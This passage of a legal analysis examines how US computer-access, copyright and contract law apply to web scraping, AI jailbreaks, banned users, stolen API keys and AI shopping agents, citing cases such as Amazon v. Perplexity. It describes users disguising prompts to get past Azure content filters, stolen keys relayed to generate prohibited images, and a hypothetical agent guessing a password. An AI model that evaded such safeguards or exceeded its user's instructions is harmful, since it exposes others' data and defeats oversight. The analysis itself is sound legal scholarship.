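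Reddit sued SerpApi, which sells a scraping tool, and Perplexity, which runs an AI answer engine, in New York under the federal Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) rather than for breach of contract. According to Reddit, the companies took its posts from Google's search results and never needed to visit Reddit. A scraper that works this way has no reason to accept Reddit's terms. The DMCA forbids people to circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, in this case SearchGuard, which Google uses to keep automated visitors out of its results pages.

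The judge let most of the DMCA claims proceed, as Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains. SerpApi and Perplexity had argued that SearchGuard does not control access because any human can read the same pages. The judge compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens a front door for residents but not for other people. But the judge dismissed the unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims because copyright law displaced them, although Thompson had found the opposite for the same two kinds of claim in the Anthropic case.

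Google's own suit against SerpApi was less successful. In July 2026 a federal judge in California permanently dismissed its DMCA claims over ordinary search results because SearchGuard did not protect copyrighted works in the way the statute requires. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* reports that she let Google refile only over results panels that contain a copyrighted item, such as a licensed image. Google has since filed an amended complaint based on permission from copyright owners, according to PPC Land's *Google's SerpApi case forces its licensing deals into the open*. The New York judge distinguished Google's case because Reddit had described specific terms in its agreement with Google that required protection against unauthorized access.

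### Do crawlers obey robots.txt?

Websites sue only a few scrapers, so the best evidence about the rest comes from robots.txt, a plain text file in which a website lists the crawlers it does not want and the pages they should leave alone. The convention dates from 1994, and obeying it is voluntary. It resembles a ban in the terms of service, but a crawler can read it automatically, so an operator that disobeys it cannot easily claim ignorance.

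In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, a paper presented in October 2025, Cui, Zha and colleagues collected 582,281 robots.txt files from the web's million most popular domains. About 7% of the files listed at least one of 18 crawlers associated with AI models. To look for signs that AI companies had ignored the files, the researchers tested whether models had memorised any of 2,622 sentences from websites in nine categories. Commercial models had memorised 382 of the sentences and open models 93. For some sites that disallowed AI crawlers, models reproduced sentences from articles almost word for word.

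This does not prove that a crawler disobeyed, because the developer might have collected the text before the website added its rule, or got a copy elsewhere, such as from a data broker. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, gathers web pages that many developers train on. Cui and colleagues counted 5,880 conflicts between the rules websites set for its crawler and the rules they set for AI companies' crawlers. They also found that FineWeb, a widely used training dataset built from Common Crawl's pages, included content from sites that explicitly restrict AI training.

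Their test of live behaviour is stronger evidence. They chose five websites that published unique real-time information and disallowed AI crawlers, and found clear cases in which OpenAI's ChatGPT-User and Perplexity's PerplexityBot had obtained that information. They also watched ChatGPT-User fetch pages that the robots.txt file on their own server disallowed, although OpenAI said in its documentation at the time that the bot obeyed such files.

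TollBit charges AI bots for access to publishers' sites, so it profits when publishers worry about bots. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of AI bot requests in the second quarter of 2025 went to pages that robots.txt disallowed, up from a little over 3% before. By the fourth quarter the share was 30%, and for ChatGPT-User it was 42%, according to Digiday, a trade publication. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports that about 15% of the AI page fetchers TollBit identified on European sites in the first half of 2026 had reached disallowed pages. This figure counts bots in one region, not requests across TollBit's network, so it does not show that compliance improved.

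A small experiment produced a different ranking. Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?* gave each of twelve AI assistants the address of a secret page that robots.txt disallowed, asked for a summary, and checked the server's logs. Nine fetched the page. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not, though both TollBit and Cui and colleagues had found ChatGPT's fetcher accessing disallowed pages. The experiment covered one website and one round of requests, so it is weak evidence of how any single company behaves.

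The companies also disagree about what robots.txt covers. A training crawler collects pages in bulk, while a page fetcher such as ChatGPT-User loads a single page when someone asks a question about it. In December 2025, OpenAI removed its promise that ChatGPT-User would comply with robots.txt, and it now says the file may not apply when a user starts the request. Google and Perplexity take a similar position, while Anthropic says all three of its bots obey the file. TollBit counts every request to a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the operator's policy, so its figures include fetches that OpenAI considers legitimate but the publisher had tried to block.

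### What did stop scrapers

Lawsuits stopped some scrapers, but slowly. They worked best against companies that had accepted the terms and had something to lose, such as hiQ. Login walls help a website because they require visitors to accept a contract and create the kind of barrier that counts under the CFAA. In *Ryanair v. Booking*, the airline argued that only logged-in users could reach the ticketing part of its website, and in 2022 a federal court in Delaware let its CFAA claims go ahead, according to Proskauer. A jury found for Ryanair in 2024, but the judge overturned the verdict in January 2025 because the airline had not proved the $5,000 loss that the statute requires.

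Technical blocking acts faster than a court. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu and Savage, 2024) compared the tools available to website owners and surveyed 203 professional artists. The artists wanted tools like robots.txt, but many lacked the technical knowledge to use them or did not control their site's settings. Blocking by a reverse proxy, a server that filters traffic between a website and its visitors, gave stronger protection, though few sites used it then. TollBit later counted a 336% rise in sites that blocked or redirected AI bots in the year to mid-2025. Since September 2026, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, has blocked training crawlers and AI agents by default on pages with advertisements in domains new to its service.

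Blocking has limits too. SerpApi allegedly got past SearchGuard by sending requests through proxy servers and imitating human visitors. A website that blocks crawlers can also lose readers. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton that found news publishers that disallowed AI crawlers in robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

Paid licences changed behaviour by giving AI companies a lawful way to get content. Reddit licenses its content for use in Google's and OpenAI's AI tools. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Le Monde and several other newspapers allowed OpenAI's crawlers while disallowing others, and attributes such exceptions to licensing deals. But a licence is only worth buying if the content is difficult to get without one. In the SerpApi case, the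 judge found it plausible that Reddit had lost profits because the scraping tool removed Perplexity's reason to pay for a licence.

### How far the comparison with AI misuse goes

Scraping resembles AI misuse. In both cases, a company offers a mass service to strangers under a standard contract and first responds to violations by telling offenders to leave. Some return under false identities, as hiQ's workers did, or get what they want through an intermediary, as Perplexity allegedly did through SerpApi.

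AI companies have some advantages over websites. Their customers have usually accepted the terms, and the companies control the servers that run their models. In *hiQ*, the Ninth Circuit feared that letting LinkedIn decide who may collect public information might give it an information monopoly. AI companies don't face that objection, because a model's answers are not public until somebody asks for them.

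Distillation is the form of AI misuse most like web scraping. A company that distils a rival's model has to collect answers in bulk, which takes time and leaves a pattern of traffic, and it may end up with a product on sale and a business to protect. The remedies that worked on hiQ could work on such a company if an American court has jurisdiction over it. The model's owner could also offer it a licence.

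Lawsuits are harder to use against most harmful misuse of AI. LinkedIn knew where to send its letter, and hiQ had lawyers to answer it, but a person who uses a chatbot to write phishing emails may have registered under a false name from another country and may have no money worth suing for. LinkedIn also spent more than five years in litigation with one company, and no AI company could do that for every account it bans.

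Cutting off access late also tends to work better against scrapers than against AI misuse. A scraper usually needs a continuing supply of pages, so a late ban still deprives it of new ones, and a court can order it to delete what it took. Someone who wants a single piece of malware may have it within minutes, and deleting the chat afterwards doesn't undo an attack. A website can also sell a scraper a licence, which isn't an option for an AI company dealing with fraud.

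The robots.txt studies give another reason to expect little from terms alone. Many of the bots studied belong to well-known companies with reputations to protect, and some of those companies had publicly promised to obey robots.txt. A substantial share of these bots' requests still went to pages that site owners had asked them not to visit. Anonymous fraudsters have much less reason to respect a usage policy.

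## Does jailbreaking a model, evading a ban or sending an AI agent count as unauthorized access?

The answer depends much more on how a person got into the system than on what they did there. Using a stolen login almost certainly violates the CFAA, and returning under a new account after a personal ban probably does. Asking for forbidden content from one's own account almost certainly does not, and a jailbreak probably does not unless it gives the user access to data they had no right to see. With AI agents, courts must also decide who accessed the system. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that a shopper who sent an agent to Amazon's website had accessed the site, and that the agent's developer had not.

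### A paying user asks for forbidden content

A subscriber who merely asks for something the usage policy forbids is in much the same position as Van Buren, so the company has almost no claim under the CFAA.

A company might try to get round this through its licence. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud computing service. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over stolen access to that service, quotes a customer agreement that grants a licence "subject to Customer's compliance". On a strict reading, a customer who requests a forbidden image immediately loses the licence and from then on is using the service without authorization. Justice Department policy bars prosecutors from making this argument, and a court would struggle to reconcile it with *Van Buren*.

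Microsoft's own practice doesn't fit the theory either. When the company confirms that a customer has abused the service, it emails them and, unless the abuse is severe or recurring, typically gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem before any suspension. The customer's login keeps working in the meantime, so Microsoft isn't treating them as an intruder.

### A user jailbreaks the model

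Jailbreaks are a harder case because the user has defeated technical measures that the developer put in place to block the answer. The legal scholars Kendra Albert and Jonathon Penney and the security researcher Ram Shankar Siva Kumar argue that jailbreaking can create liability under the CFAA.

Azure's safeguards show how a filter can resemble a gate. According to Microsoft, separate software checks both the customer's prompt and the model's answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By default, the software withholds the answer until it has finished checking and returns an error if the answer fails. Only customers whom Microsoft has approved get full control over the filters. Microsoft's computers can therefore hold an answer that one customer may receive and another may not, much like a file that only some employees can open. A customer who disguises a request to get past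 the filter has arguably obtained information that Microsoft had closed to them.

Henderson and Lemley, who think the CFAA offers AI companies "limited recourse", reply that persuading a model is not hacking. A jailbreaker types text into a box that the company provides and reads what comes back, without using anyone else's password or account. The answer usually doesn't exist until the request produces it, so the company was not keeping it in a closed area. Filters also rely on estimates. Microsoft's filters grade content on four levels, from safe to high severity, and a request that fails in one wording may pass in another. The gates test is hard to apply to such filters because it depends on whether a person can or cannot enter.

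Persuading a model can still count as unauthorized access, because a model is not an employee who can give permission on the company's behalf. Attackers have long broken into databases by typing commands into ordinary web forms, and the fact that they only entered text is no defence. It matters more what the text gives the user access to. If a prompt makes a company's chatbot disclose other customers' records, or makes an agent fetch documents that the user isn't allowed to read, the user has reached an area that was off limits, and the claim is about as strong as it would be against any other intruder. If the prompt only produces an image or instructions that the model would normally refuse to give, the user has reached only the model, which they had permission to use.

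Any remaining doubt favours the jailbreaker, because the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute and the rule of lenity requires courts to resolve real ambiguity in such statutes in the defendant's favour. Judge Milan Smith (2026) relied on that rule in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* when he declined to extend the Act to the developer of an AI shopping agent. A company suing over an ordinary jailbreak would need a court to accept an extension at least as novel.

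Microsoft's lawyers seem to have seen the same difficulty. Their complaint treats the evasion of Azure's content filters as a DMCA violation, on the theory that the filtering software is itself a copyrighted work. That theory is also awkward, because the defendants wanted pictures and had no evident interest in the filter's code. The CFAA claim rests on stolen logins. This is only modest evidence about whether jailbreaking violates the CFAA, because a plaintiff with a strong claim has little reason to add a doubtful one.

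### A banned user returns, or someone uses a stolen key

In late July 2024 Microsoft noticed that someone was using API keys from several of its customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, to generate prohibited content. An API key is a long random code that a program sends with each request to identify the customer, so anyone who has the code can use the service in that customer's name. According to the complaint, the defendants wrote a simple program for requesting images and ran a relay server that passed the requests to Microsoft's Azure service with the stolen keys. They used the service to make thousands of harmful images, and some users made sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

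In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it accused of running an Azure abuse network, in a federal court in Virginia. By 10 January 2025 a judge had authorized the company to seize a website the group used, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) attributed the scheme to a network the company calls Storm-2139, whose members had collected exposed customer credentials from public sources.

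The claim of unauthorized access is strong because it doesn't depend on the usage policy. Microsoft alleges that the computers behind the service are closed to the general public, that users must prove they are licensed customers, and that the defendants got in with other people's credentials. It sued three anonymous defendants, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, even though they had apparently made nothing that broke its terms. But it left one of the four named defendants out of the CFAA count. According to the complaint, that person's software was designed for Google's cloud, so they may have done much the same thing as the others, but not on Microsoft's computers.

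Microsoft says its staff and outside lawyers spent months investigating and repairing the problem, at a cost well over the $5,000 that the loss rule requires. Microsoft's claim may have been weaker on damage. The part of the Act that the complaint cites covers unauthorized access that causes both damage and loss, and a person can steal a computing service without harming the computers that supply it.

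The suit shut down the group's websites. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a running list of the company's actions against cybercrime, reports that a court ordered the seizure of the domains through which the group sold access, which cut off its revenue. The entry mentions no verdict, damages or arrests, although the list records arrests in one other case and prison sentences in another. Judges usually grant seizure orders after hearing only from the plaintiff, so the order is weak evidence of whether the claim would have succeeded if the defendants had contested it. Microsoft had also dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complications if criminal proceedings ran alongside the lawsuit.

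A banned user who opens a new account has a better defence than someone with a stolen key, because the new account is their own and the company let them sign up. But the company can rely on the revocation rule from *Power Ventures*, and its claim is stronger if it clearly barred the person rather than just disabling an account. A letter that names the person and forbids them to return does this more clearly than an automated notice that an account has been disabled, particularly if the notice went to an email address that the person set up under a false name and no longer reads.

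Anyone who thinks, as Kerr does, that only technical barriers count may also doubt that a company has closed a gate if it gives a new login to anyone with an email address. But false registration details help the company's case, because they suggest the person knew it would have refused them under their real name.

Microsoft has made a similar claim in a case unrelated to AI models. According to Internet Cases, a law blog, the company alleged that two defendants created more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts to get certificates that make software look trustworthy, then sold them to criminals who used them to disguise malware. Microsoft sued under the CFAA and for breach of contract, among other claims, and obtained an order barring access to a domain name. The same argument would apply to a company that uses batches of false accounts to distil a rival's model after the rival has told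 it to stop.

### An AI agent acts on someone else's website

An AI agent can use a website through its user's own account, clicking and buying as the user would. The user has permission to use the site, but its owner may not want the agent there. Amazon and Perplexity have been litigating this conflict since November 2025.

In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser much like Google Chrome but with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon when the user asks. Amazon, which launched its own AI agents that year, had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use its store. It repeated this once the Assistant started shopping there.

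Amazon alleged that the Assistant broke its terms of service and concealed that it was an agent. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short label called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use a label that would reveal the agent and let Amazon block it. Amazon initially identified and blocked the Assistant anyway, and the companies dispute whether Perplexity then deliberately altered the label. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports that Amazon also sent a cease-and-desist demand. When neither the blocks nor the demand worked, Amazon sued under the CFAA and California's equivalent law.

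These facts resemble *Power Ventures*, in which users had also shared their accounts willingly and the platform had told the company to stop. Jones Day noted that no court had applied that decision to AI agents before this dispute. Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco did so on 9 March 2026, when she granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She also accepted that the hours Amazon's employees had spent building tools to block Comet counted towards the $5,000 loss. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026) explained that, under the decision, an agent could break the law by ignoring a website's ban even if the account holder had let it in.

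Chesney thought the question was close, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Her order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March, the day the ban was due to start.

The appeal depended on the meaning of "access", and therefore on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's own computer. When the user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon's servers exchange data only with the user's browser, never directly with Perplexity's servers.

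Perplexity compared this to Apple's Safari browser filling in a shopper's address and payment details at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari only displays pages, whereas the Assistant navigates the store by itself on instructions from Perplexity's servers. Amazon cited Perplexity's description of a product that "behaves like an efficient human shopper".

On 4 August 2026 a three-judge panel set aside the injunction against Perplexity. Smith, who wrote the opinion, started from the statute's text, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. He read that word to cover people and companies, and considered the Assistant, however advanced, a tool. He concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had entered Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity did not enter them merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. The claim under California law failed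 for the same reason, even if that law defines access more broadly.

Smith also reasoned that, under Amazon's reading, a customer who asked the Assistant to buy something might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding a crime. He thought it unlikely that Congress had intended that.

His treatment of *Power Ventures* is less convincing. He wrote that the two cases differed "in several respects" but gave only one difference, which was that the earlier judges had assumed without discussion that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers. He also conceded that their description of the facts implied that it had. Cooley distinguishes the cases more clearly. Power Ventures' own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine, whereas Comet's traffic with Amazon goes through the user's computer.

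If that is the dividing line, liability depends on how the developer builds the agent. An agent that runs in its developer's data centre and opens Amazon from there would look much more like Power Ventures, even if the user gave it the same instruction and received the same parcel. Smith limited his ruling to the facts before him and did not decide whether a developer with more control over its agent could itself be the one gaining entry. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) infers that an agent's technical design may greatly affect its developer's risk.

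Digital rights groups welcomed the result. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had told the court that Perplexity does not itself access Amazon's servers. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which had also filed a brief, said that computer crime laws should not penalise tools that automate people's access to their own information. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) thought the court had replaced a bad precedent with a better one, but warned that Perplexity might still face legal trouble.

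Commenting on McCarthy's post, law professor Eric Goldman asked what the ruling means for Perplexity's users. If they are the ones accessing Amazon, Amazon might sue them instead. A CFAA claim would be weak against a customer with an account in good standing, because shopping with a forbidden tool breaks a rule about how to use the site. It would be stronger if Amazon had banned that customer personally. Goldman also recalled Ticketmaster's 2007 win against RMG, which supplied software that ticket brokers apparently ran themselves to buy up scarce tickets. That result suggests Amazon could still beat Perplexity on other legal theories.

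The ruling means that if an agent running on the user's computer is only a tool, a person who tells it to break into a company's network has accessed that network, as they would have with any other hacking software. Liability is less clear when an agent goes beyond its instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare prices and it guesses a password along the way. The CFAA requires intentional access, and this user intended no break-in. The agent is not a person, and on Smith's reasoning its developer may not have accessed the system either. It is possible that nobody would be liable under the Act, though the developer might still face other claims.

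On 18 August Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case en banc, meaning before a larger group of its judges (Yona, 2026). According to MediaPost, Amazon argued that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set the terms on which AI agents may enter their systems. Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (2026) reported that Amazon also argued the panel had applied the wrong standard in reviewing Chesney's order. The court rejected the request on 10 September and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

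The lawsuit continues in the district court. The panel ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win, based on the evidence available early in the case. It did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorization or whether Amazon's costs count as a loss. Chesney's order did not address Amazon's claim under another part of the CFAA, and Amazon did not raise that claim on appeal.

Better evidence could also help Amazon if it sought another injunction. Smith found little proof that Amazon had suffered lasting harm. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method and that it created security risks. But only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that site was not Amazon.

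Smith also left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, for the Assistant's actions. In a footnote he added that the outcome did not impair Amazon's ability to regulate its own users' access through its terms of service.

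## Could an AI company win a lawsuit over a breach of its terms?

An AI company that has no claim under the CFAA can still sue a customer for breach of contract. Its chances depend on which term the customer broke. A registered user who lied to get an account or came back after a ban would be the easiest to beat, and a competitor that used the company's AI outputs to train its own model would probably be the hardest. Even if it won, the company might recover little, because it would have to prove how much money the breach cost it.

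Henderson and Lemley devised a hypothetical case that shows most of the problems. A group inside the United States runs a disinformation campaign with the free version of ChatGPT, which needs no login. Its members disguise their connections, paste other people's social media posts into the chatbot, and publish its answers as replies to real users. Newspapers blame OpenAI, which sues the group's leaders for breach of contract. OpenAI's policy forbids the campaign, but to win, OpenAI must also show that the group agreed to the policy, that federal copyright law does not preempt the claim, and that a court can grant a useful remedy.

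### Did the group agree to the terms?

American courts look at how a website presented its terms. With clickwrap, the user clicks a button or ticks a box to accept them. With browsewrap, the terms sit behind a link, and the company treats any use of the site as acceptance. With a sign-in wrap, a notice near the sign-up button warns that continuing means accepting the terms, but the user never separately agrees to them. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit treated clickwrap as enforceable, browsewrap as unenforceable and sign-in wraps as "somewhere in the middle". Most courts want a conspicuous link on the front page that users can find without scrolling or searching.

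Most AI companies can meet this low standard. Anthropic uses clickwrap for Claude accounts, and Meta and Stability AI, which makes image generators, use it for downloads from their official repositories. ChatGPT's position is less clear. Henderson and Lemley call its arrangement a sign-in wrap in their text but a browsewrap in the caption under their screenshot of the same page, a difference that could decide a case in the Ninth Circuit.

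The disinformation group never signed up, so OpenAI would have to argue that its members agreed by typing into a chatbot that displayed a link to the terms. It would also have to prove that they were the people typing. If they had opened accounts, OpenAI could produce a record of when each member accepted the terms. False names would make the members harder to find but wouldn't undo the agreement.

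A valid contract can contain unenforceable clauses. A company may turn customers away for almost any reason, but a court can still refuse to enforce a condition the company attached to its service.

### Why not sue for copyright infringement?

Copyright would be a better tool than contract because it binds everyone, including people who never agreed to the terms. Software companies routinely license programs on certain conditions, and a user who ignores a condition tied to the licence infringes the copyright. In 2008 a federal appeals court confirmed in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* that this works even for software that its author gives away. But the company has to own a copyright in whatever the user copied, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that AI companies own one in anything that matters.

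A model's answers have no human author, and the US Copyright Office registers only human work. In guidance issued in March 2023, the Office compared a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. If someone asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the model determines the rhymes and the words. If a user heavily reworks an answer, the user may own the result, but the company would not.

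The weights, the billions of numbers that make up a model, are probably no better protected. Developers choose the training data and the method, but an automatic process sets the individual values. Copyright also excludes methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output. One objection is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of a program that a person wrote, and nobody wrote an earlier version of the weights.

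As a fallback, developers could claim a copyright in the selection of their training data, but most of them collect what they can find on the public web and filter it with software, which leaves little room for creative choice. They could also train a model to memorise text that they own and then argue that every copy of the model contains that text. This would concede what authors and publishers are trying to prove against them in court. The program that runs the weights probably qualifies for copyright, but users can replace it with another.

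In March 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown notices over unofficial copies of its first Llama model. It gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices. No court ruled on the question, so the episode mainly shows the practical difficulty of enforcement.

A copyright claim by OpenAI against the disinformation group would fail, because other people own the copyright in the posts the group pasted in, and probably nobody owns the copyright in the replies the model generated.

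### When copyright law displaces a contract

The lack of a copyright can also damage the contract claim. Contracts are a matter of state law, and section 301 of the federal Copyright Act cancels, or "preempts," state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Without this rule, a company could use state law to create a monopoly that Congress had chosen not to grant. Courts usually look for an "extra element" that makes the claim different in kind from an infringement claim. They disagree about whether a contract is enough by itself, as Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024) explains.

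The leading case for enforcement is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, which the Seventh Circuit decided in 1996. ProCD sold a database of telephone listings with a licence inside the box that barred commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and put the listings online for profit. Copyright didn't protect the listings, but Judge Frank Easterbrook enforced the licence. He reasoned that a copyright restricts strangers, while "a simple two-party contract" affects only the people who made it, so the two are not equivalent. Many courts have followed this reasoning, under which copyright law almost never displaces a contract.

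The Second Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Genius v. Google* in 2022. Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, and its terms banned copying. It accused Google of taking transcriptions through an intermediary and displaying them in search results, drawing visitors away from its site. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and Google argued that it had paid the people who did. The court held that Genius was trying to control reproduction, which is a copyright owner's right, and that federal law therefore displaced its contract claim.

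The Second and Sixth Circuits apply the rule even to material that copyright doesn't protect, if it is the kind of thing copyright covers, such as text or images. So a chatbot's answer may count as a literary work for this purpose even if copyright doesn't protect it, although no court had directly decided the point when Henderson and Lemley wrote. They wrote that the Ninth Circuit, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, is only "perhaps" on the Second Circuit's side, but a 2017 survey by the law professor Guy Rub had listed it among the courts that follow *ProCD*.

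Rub and many other scholars think courts should instead apply conflict preemption, under which a judge considers whether enforcing the contract would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve with the Copyright Act, however the claim is labelled. Easterbrook never ruled on conflict preemption in *ProCD*, although the parties had argued it.

### X Corp. v. Bright Data

William Alsup, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, took up that approach in May 2024. X had sued Bright Data, the scraping company that had beaten Meta in court a few months earlier. X's terms banned scraping "in any form, for any purpose" without its written consent, while X sold access to the same data. X argued that Bright Data had accepted the terms twice, by using the site and by registering an account in 2016 to promote its products. But X never alleged that Bright Data had scraped through that account or any other,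 according to the ruling, *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (N.D. Cal. 2024).

X complained that Bright Data had entered X's computers and had copied and sold X's data. Alsup dismissed the claims about entry because X had described no real harm to its servers, and the claims about copying and selling because copyright law displaced them.

Alsup's reasoning on copying began with X's own terms, under which users keep the copyright in their posts and give X a non-exclusive licence. That licence allows X to show the posts but not to stop anyone else from copying them. X was using its contract to claim that power while avoiding the legal burdens of owning the content. Alsup wrote that X would "entrench its own private copyright system", and he found three conflicts with the Copyright Act. X's ban took away users' choice about whether other people could copy their posts. It cancelled fair use, the rule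 that allows some copying without permission, because it made no such exception. And it gave X control over facts such as user names and numbers of likes, which Congress had left free for everyone.

Alsup limited the ruling. The case involved standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people, not a contract negotiated by two sophisticated parties. He also suggested that state-law claims to protect users' privacy might survive.

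In *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, published on Eric Goldman's blog, Rub welcomed the ruling and pointed out a tactical advantage of conflict preemption, which let Alsup avoid several Ninth Circuit decisions that had refused to let section 301 defeat contract claims. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that Alsup's test came from *In re Jackson*, a 2020 Second Circuit case. In *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues*, Meeker (2024) compared the ruling with a suit against the television maker Vizio over open-source software. A federal judge had sent that suit back to state court as a pure contract case, and Meeker thought Alsup's approach might give the losing side grounds for an appeal.

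X tried again with new lawyers, and in November 2024 a later order in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (Alsup, 2024) revived part of the case. X now alleged that each scraper burdened its servers at least a million times as much as an ordinary user. It said that scrapers made up only 3 to 5% of its traffic but 99% of the requests to some parts of the site, and that it spent more than $100 million a year on extra capacity as a result. It also alleged that scraping on Bright Data's scale required large numbers of fake accounts. Alsup allowed a claim for interference with X's servers and new claims under the CFAA and the DMCA, whose adequacy Bright Data did not dispute at that stage. According to the law blog internetcases, he also let X sue for breach of contract over the strain on its servers. MLex's *California federal judge limits X Corp. data-scraping case to claims over access* (2024) reports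 that he again rejected the claims over copying.

Bright Data then filed antitrust counterclaims in December 2024, according to *Catching Up on the Heavyweight Scraping Battle Between X and Bright Data* (2025) on Eric Goldman's blog. X asked the judge to dismiss them and mostly failed in April 2025, according to Law360's running page on the case, *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2023). Bright Data could continue to accuse X of monopolising the American market for "public-square data".

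A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and Judge Thompson reached the opposite result on Reddit's contract claim when she sent its suit against Anthropic back to state court. Crowell & Moring expects her decision to encourage more plaintiffs to bring such claims in state courts.

### Which of the AI companies' terms would hold up?

The ban on training competing models is the term most open to legal challenge. The developer has no copyright in the answers and has told its customers that the answers belong to them. Yet the ban restricts what customers may make from those answers, and it has no exception for fair use, the defence developers rely on when they train on other people's writing. Henderson and Lemley conclude that all of Alsup's objections apply to the ban, and they consider *Genius* almost the same case.

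A developer could reply that X's posts and Genius's lyrics were on public pages, while a model's answer goes to one customer, who has usually accepted the terms and often paid. Enforcing the ban takes nothing out of the public domain, because the answer was never in it, and a court that follows *ProCD* would probably treat the terms as an ordinary bargain. But Alsup objected both to the loss of public data and to standard terms that bind millions of people, and an AI company's terms are just as standard as X's.

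Competition law adds a second difficulty for the training ban. A company can generally refuse to serve a rival, and hiQ's antitrust claims against LinkedIn failed partly for that reason. Courts are more suspicious of a company that will deal with customers only if they promise not to compete. In 2024 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a complaint alleging that LinkedIn gave firms better access to its data interfaces if they had signed such promises. California also voids non-compete agreements as a matter of public policy. If a developer found a copyright to sue on, the defendant could argue that the developer had misused it. An appeals court accepted this defence in 1990 against a software company whose licence barred customers from competing for 99 years.

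Bans on harmful uses have a better chance, because the company objects to the harm and not to the copying. A rule against impersonating real people protects privacy, for example, and a rule against malware protects the public. Henderson and Lemley compare these bans to a Ninth Circuit case about surfers whose photograph the clothing company Abercrombie & Fitch had used in its advertising. Copyright law didn't displace the surfers' claim, because Abercrombie had not only republished the picture but also named them and sold copies of the T-shirts they were wearing.

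OpenAI could argue along the same lines against the disinformation group. Its claim concerns deception and the damage to its own reputation, since it would have had no complaint if someone had published the same sentences openly as a chatbot's work. The group would answer that it only reproduced and displayed text that OpenAI doesn't own. Henderson and Lemley think such terms should survive, much as Alsup thought privacy laws should, but they warn that a wide reading of his ruling could defeat the terms too.

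Some rules that look like responsible-use terms are really about copying. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, once warned users whose infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." If Midjourney had sued under that clause, it would have been asking a court to enforce other people's copyrights through its own contract, much as Genius tried to do. Midjourney later removed the clause.

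An AI company would have its strongest case under rules about access, such as the bans on false registration and on returning after a ban. These rules don't restrict what anyone does with a text, so they don't resemble copyright. The decided cases also support this view. Judge Alsup let X's access claims go ahead while dismissing the rest, and Judge Chen found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's agreement partly through fake accounts. Microsoft has also sued for breach of contract over fraudulent accounts on another of its services. These rules would not cover the disinformation group, which had no account, was not in a forbidden country, and had never been banned.

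### What could a court award?

Suppose OpenAI got past all of this. Contract damages are meant to cover the loss the breach caused, and the plaintiff has to prove the amount with reasonable certainty. The group used a free service, so OpenAI lost no fees, and producing the replies would have cost little. Its real injury is the bad press, and it would be very hard to show how much a week of headlines cost a company that was also in the news for many other reasons.

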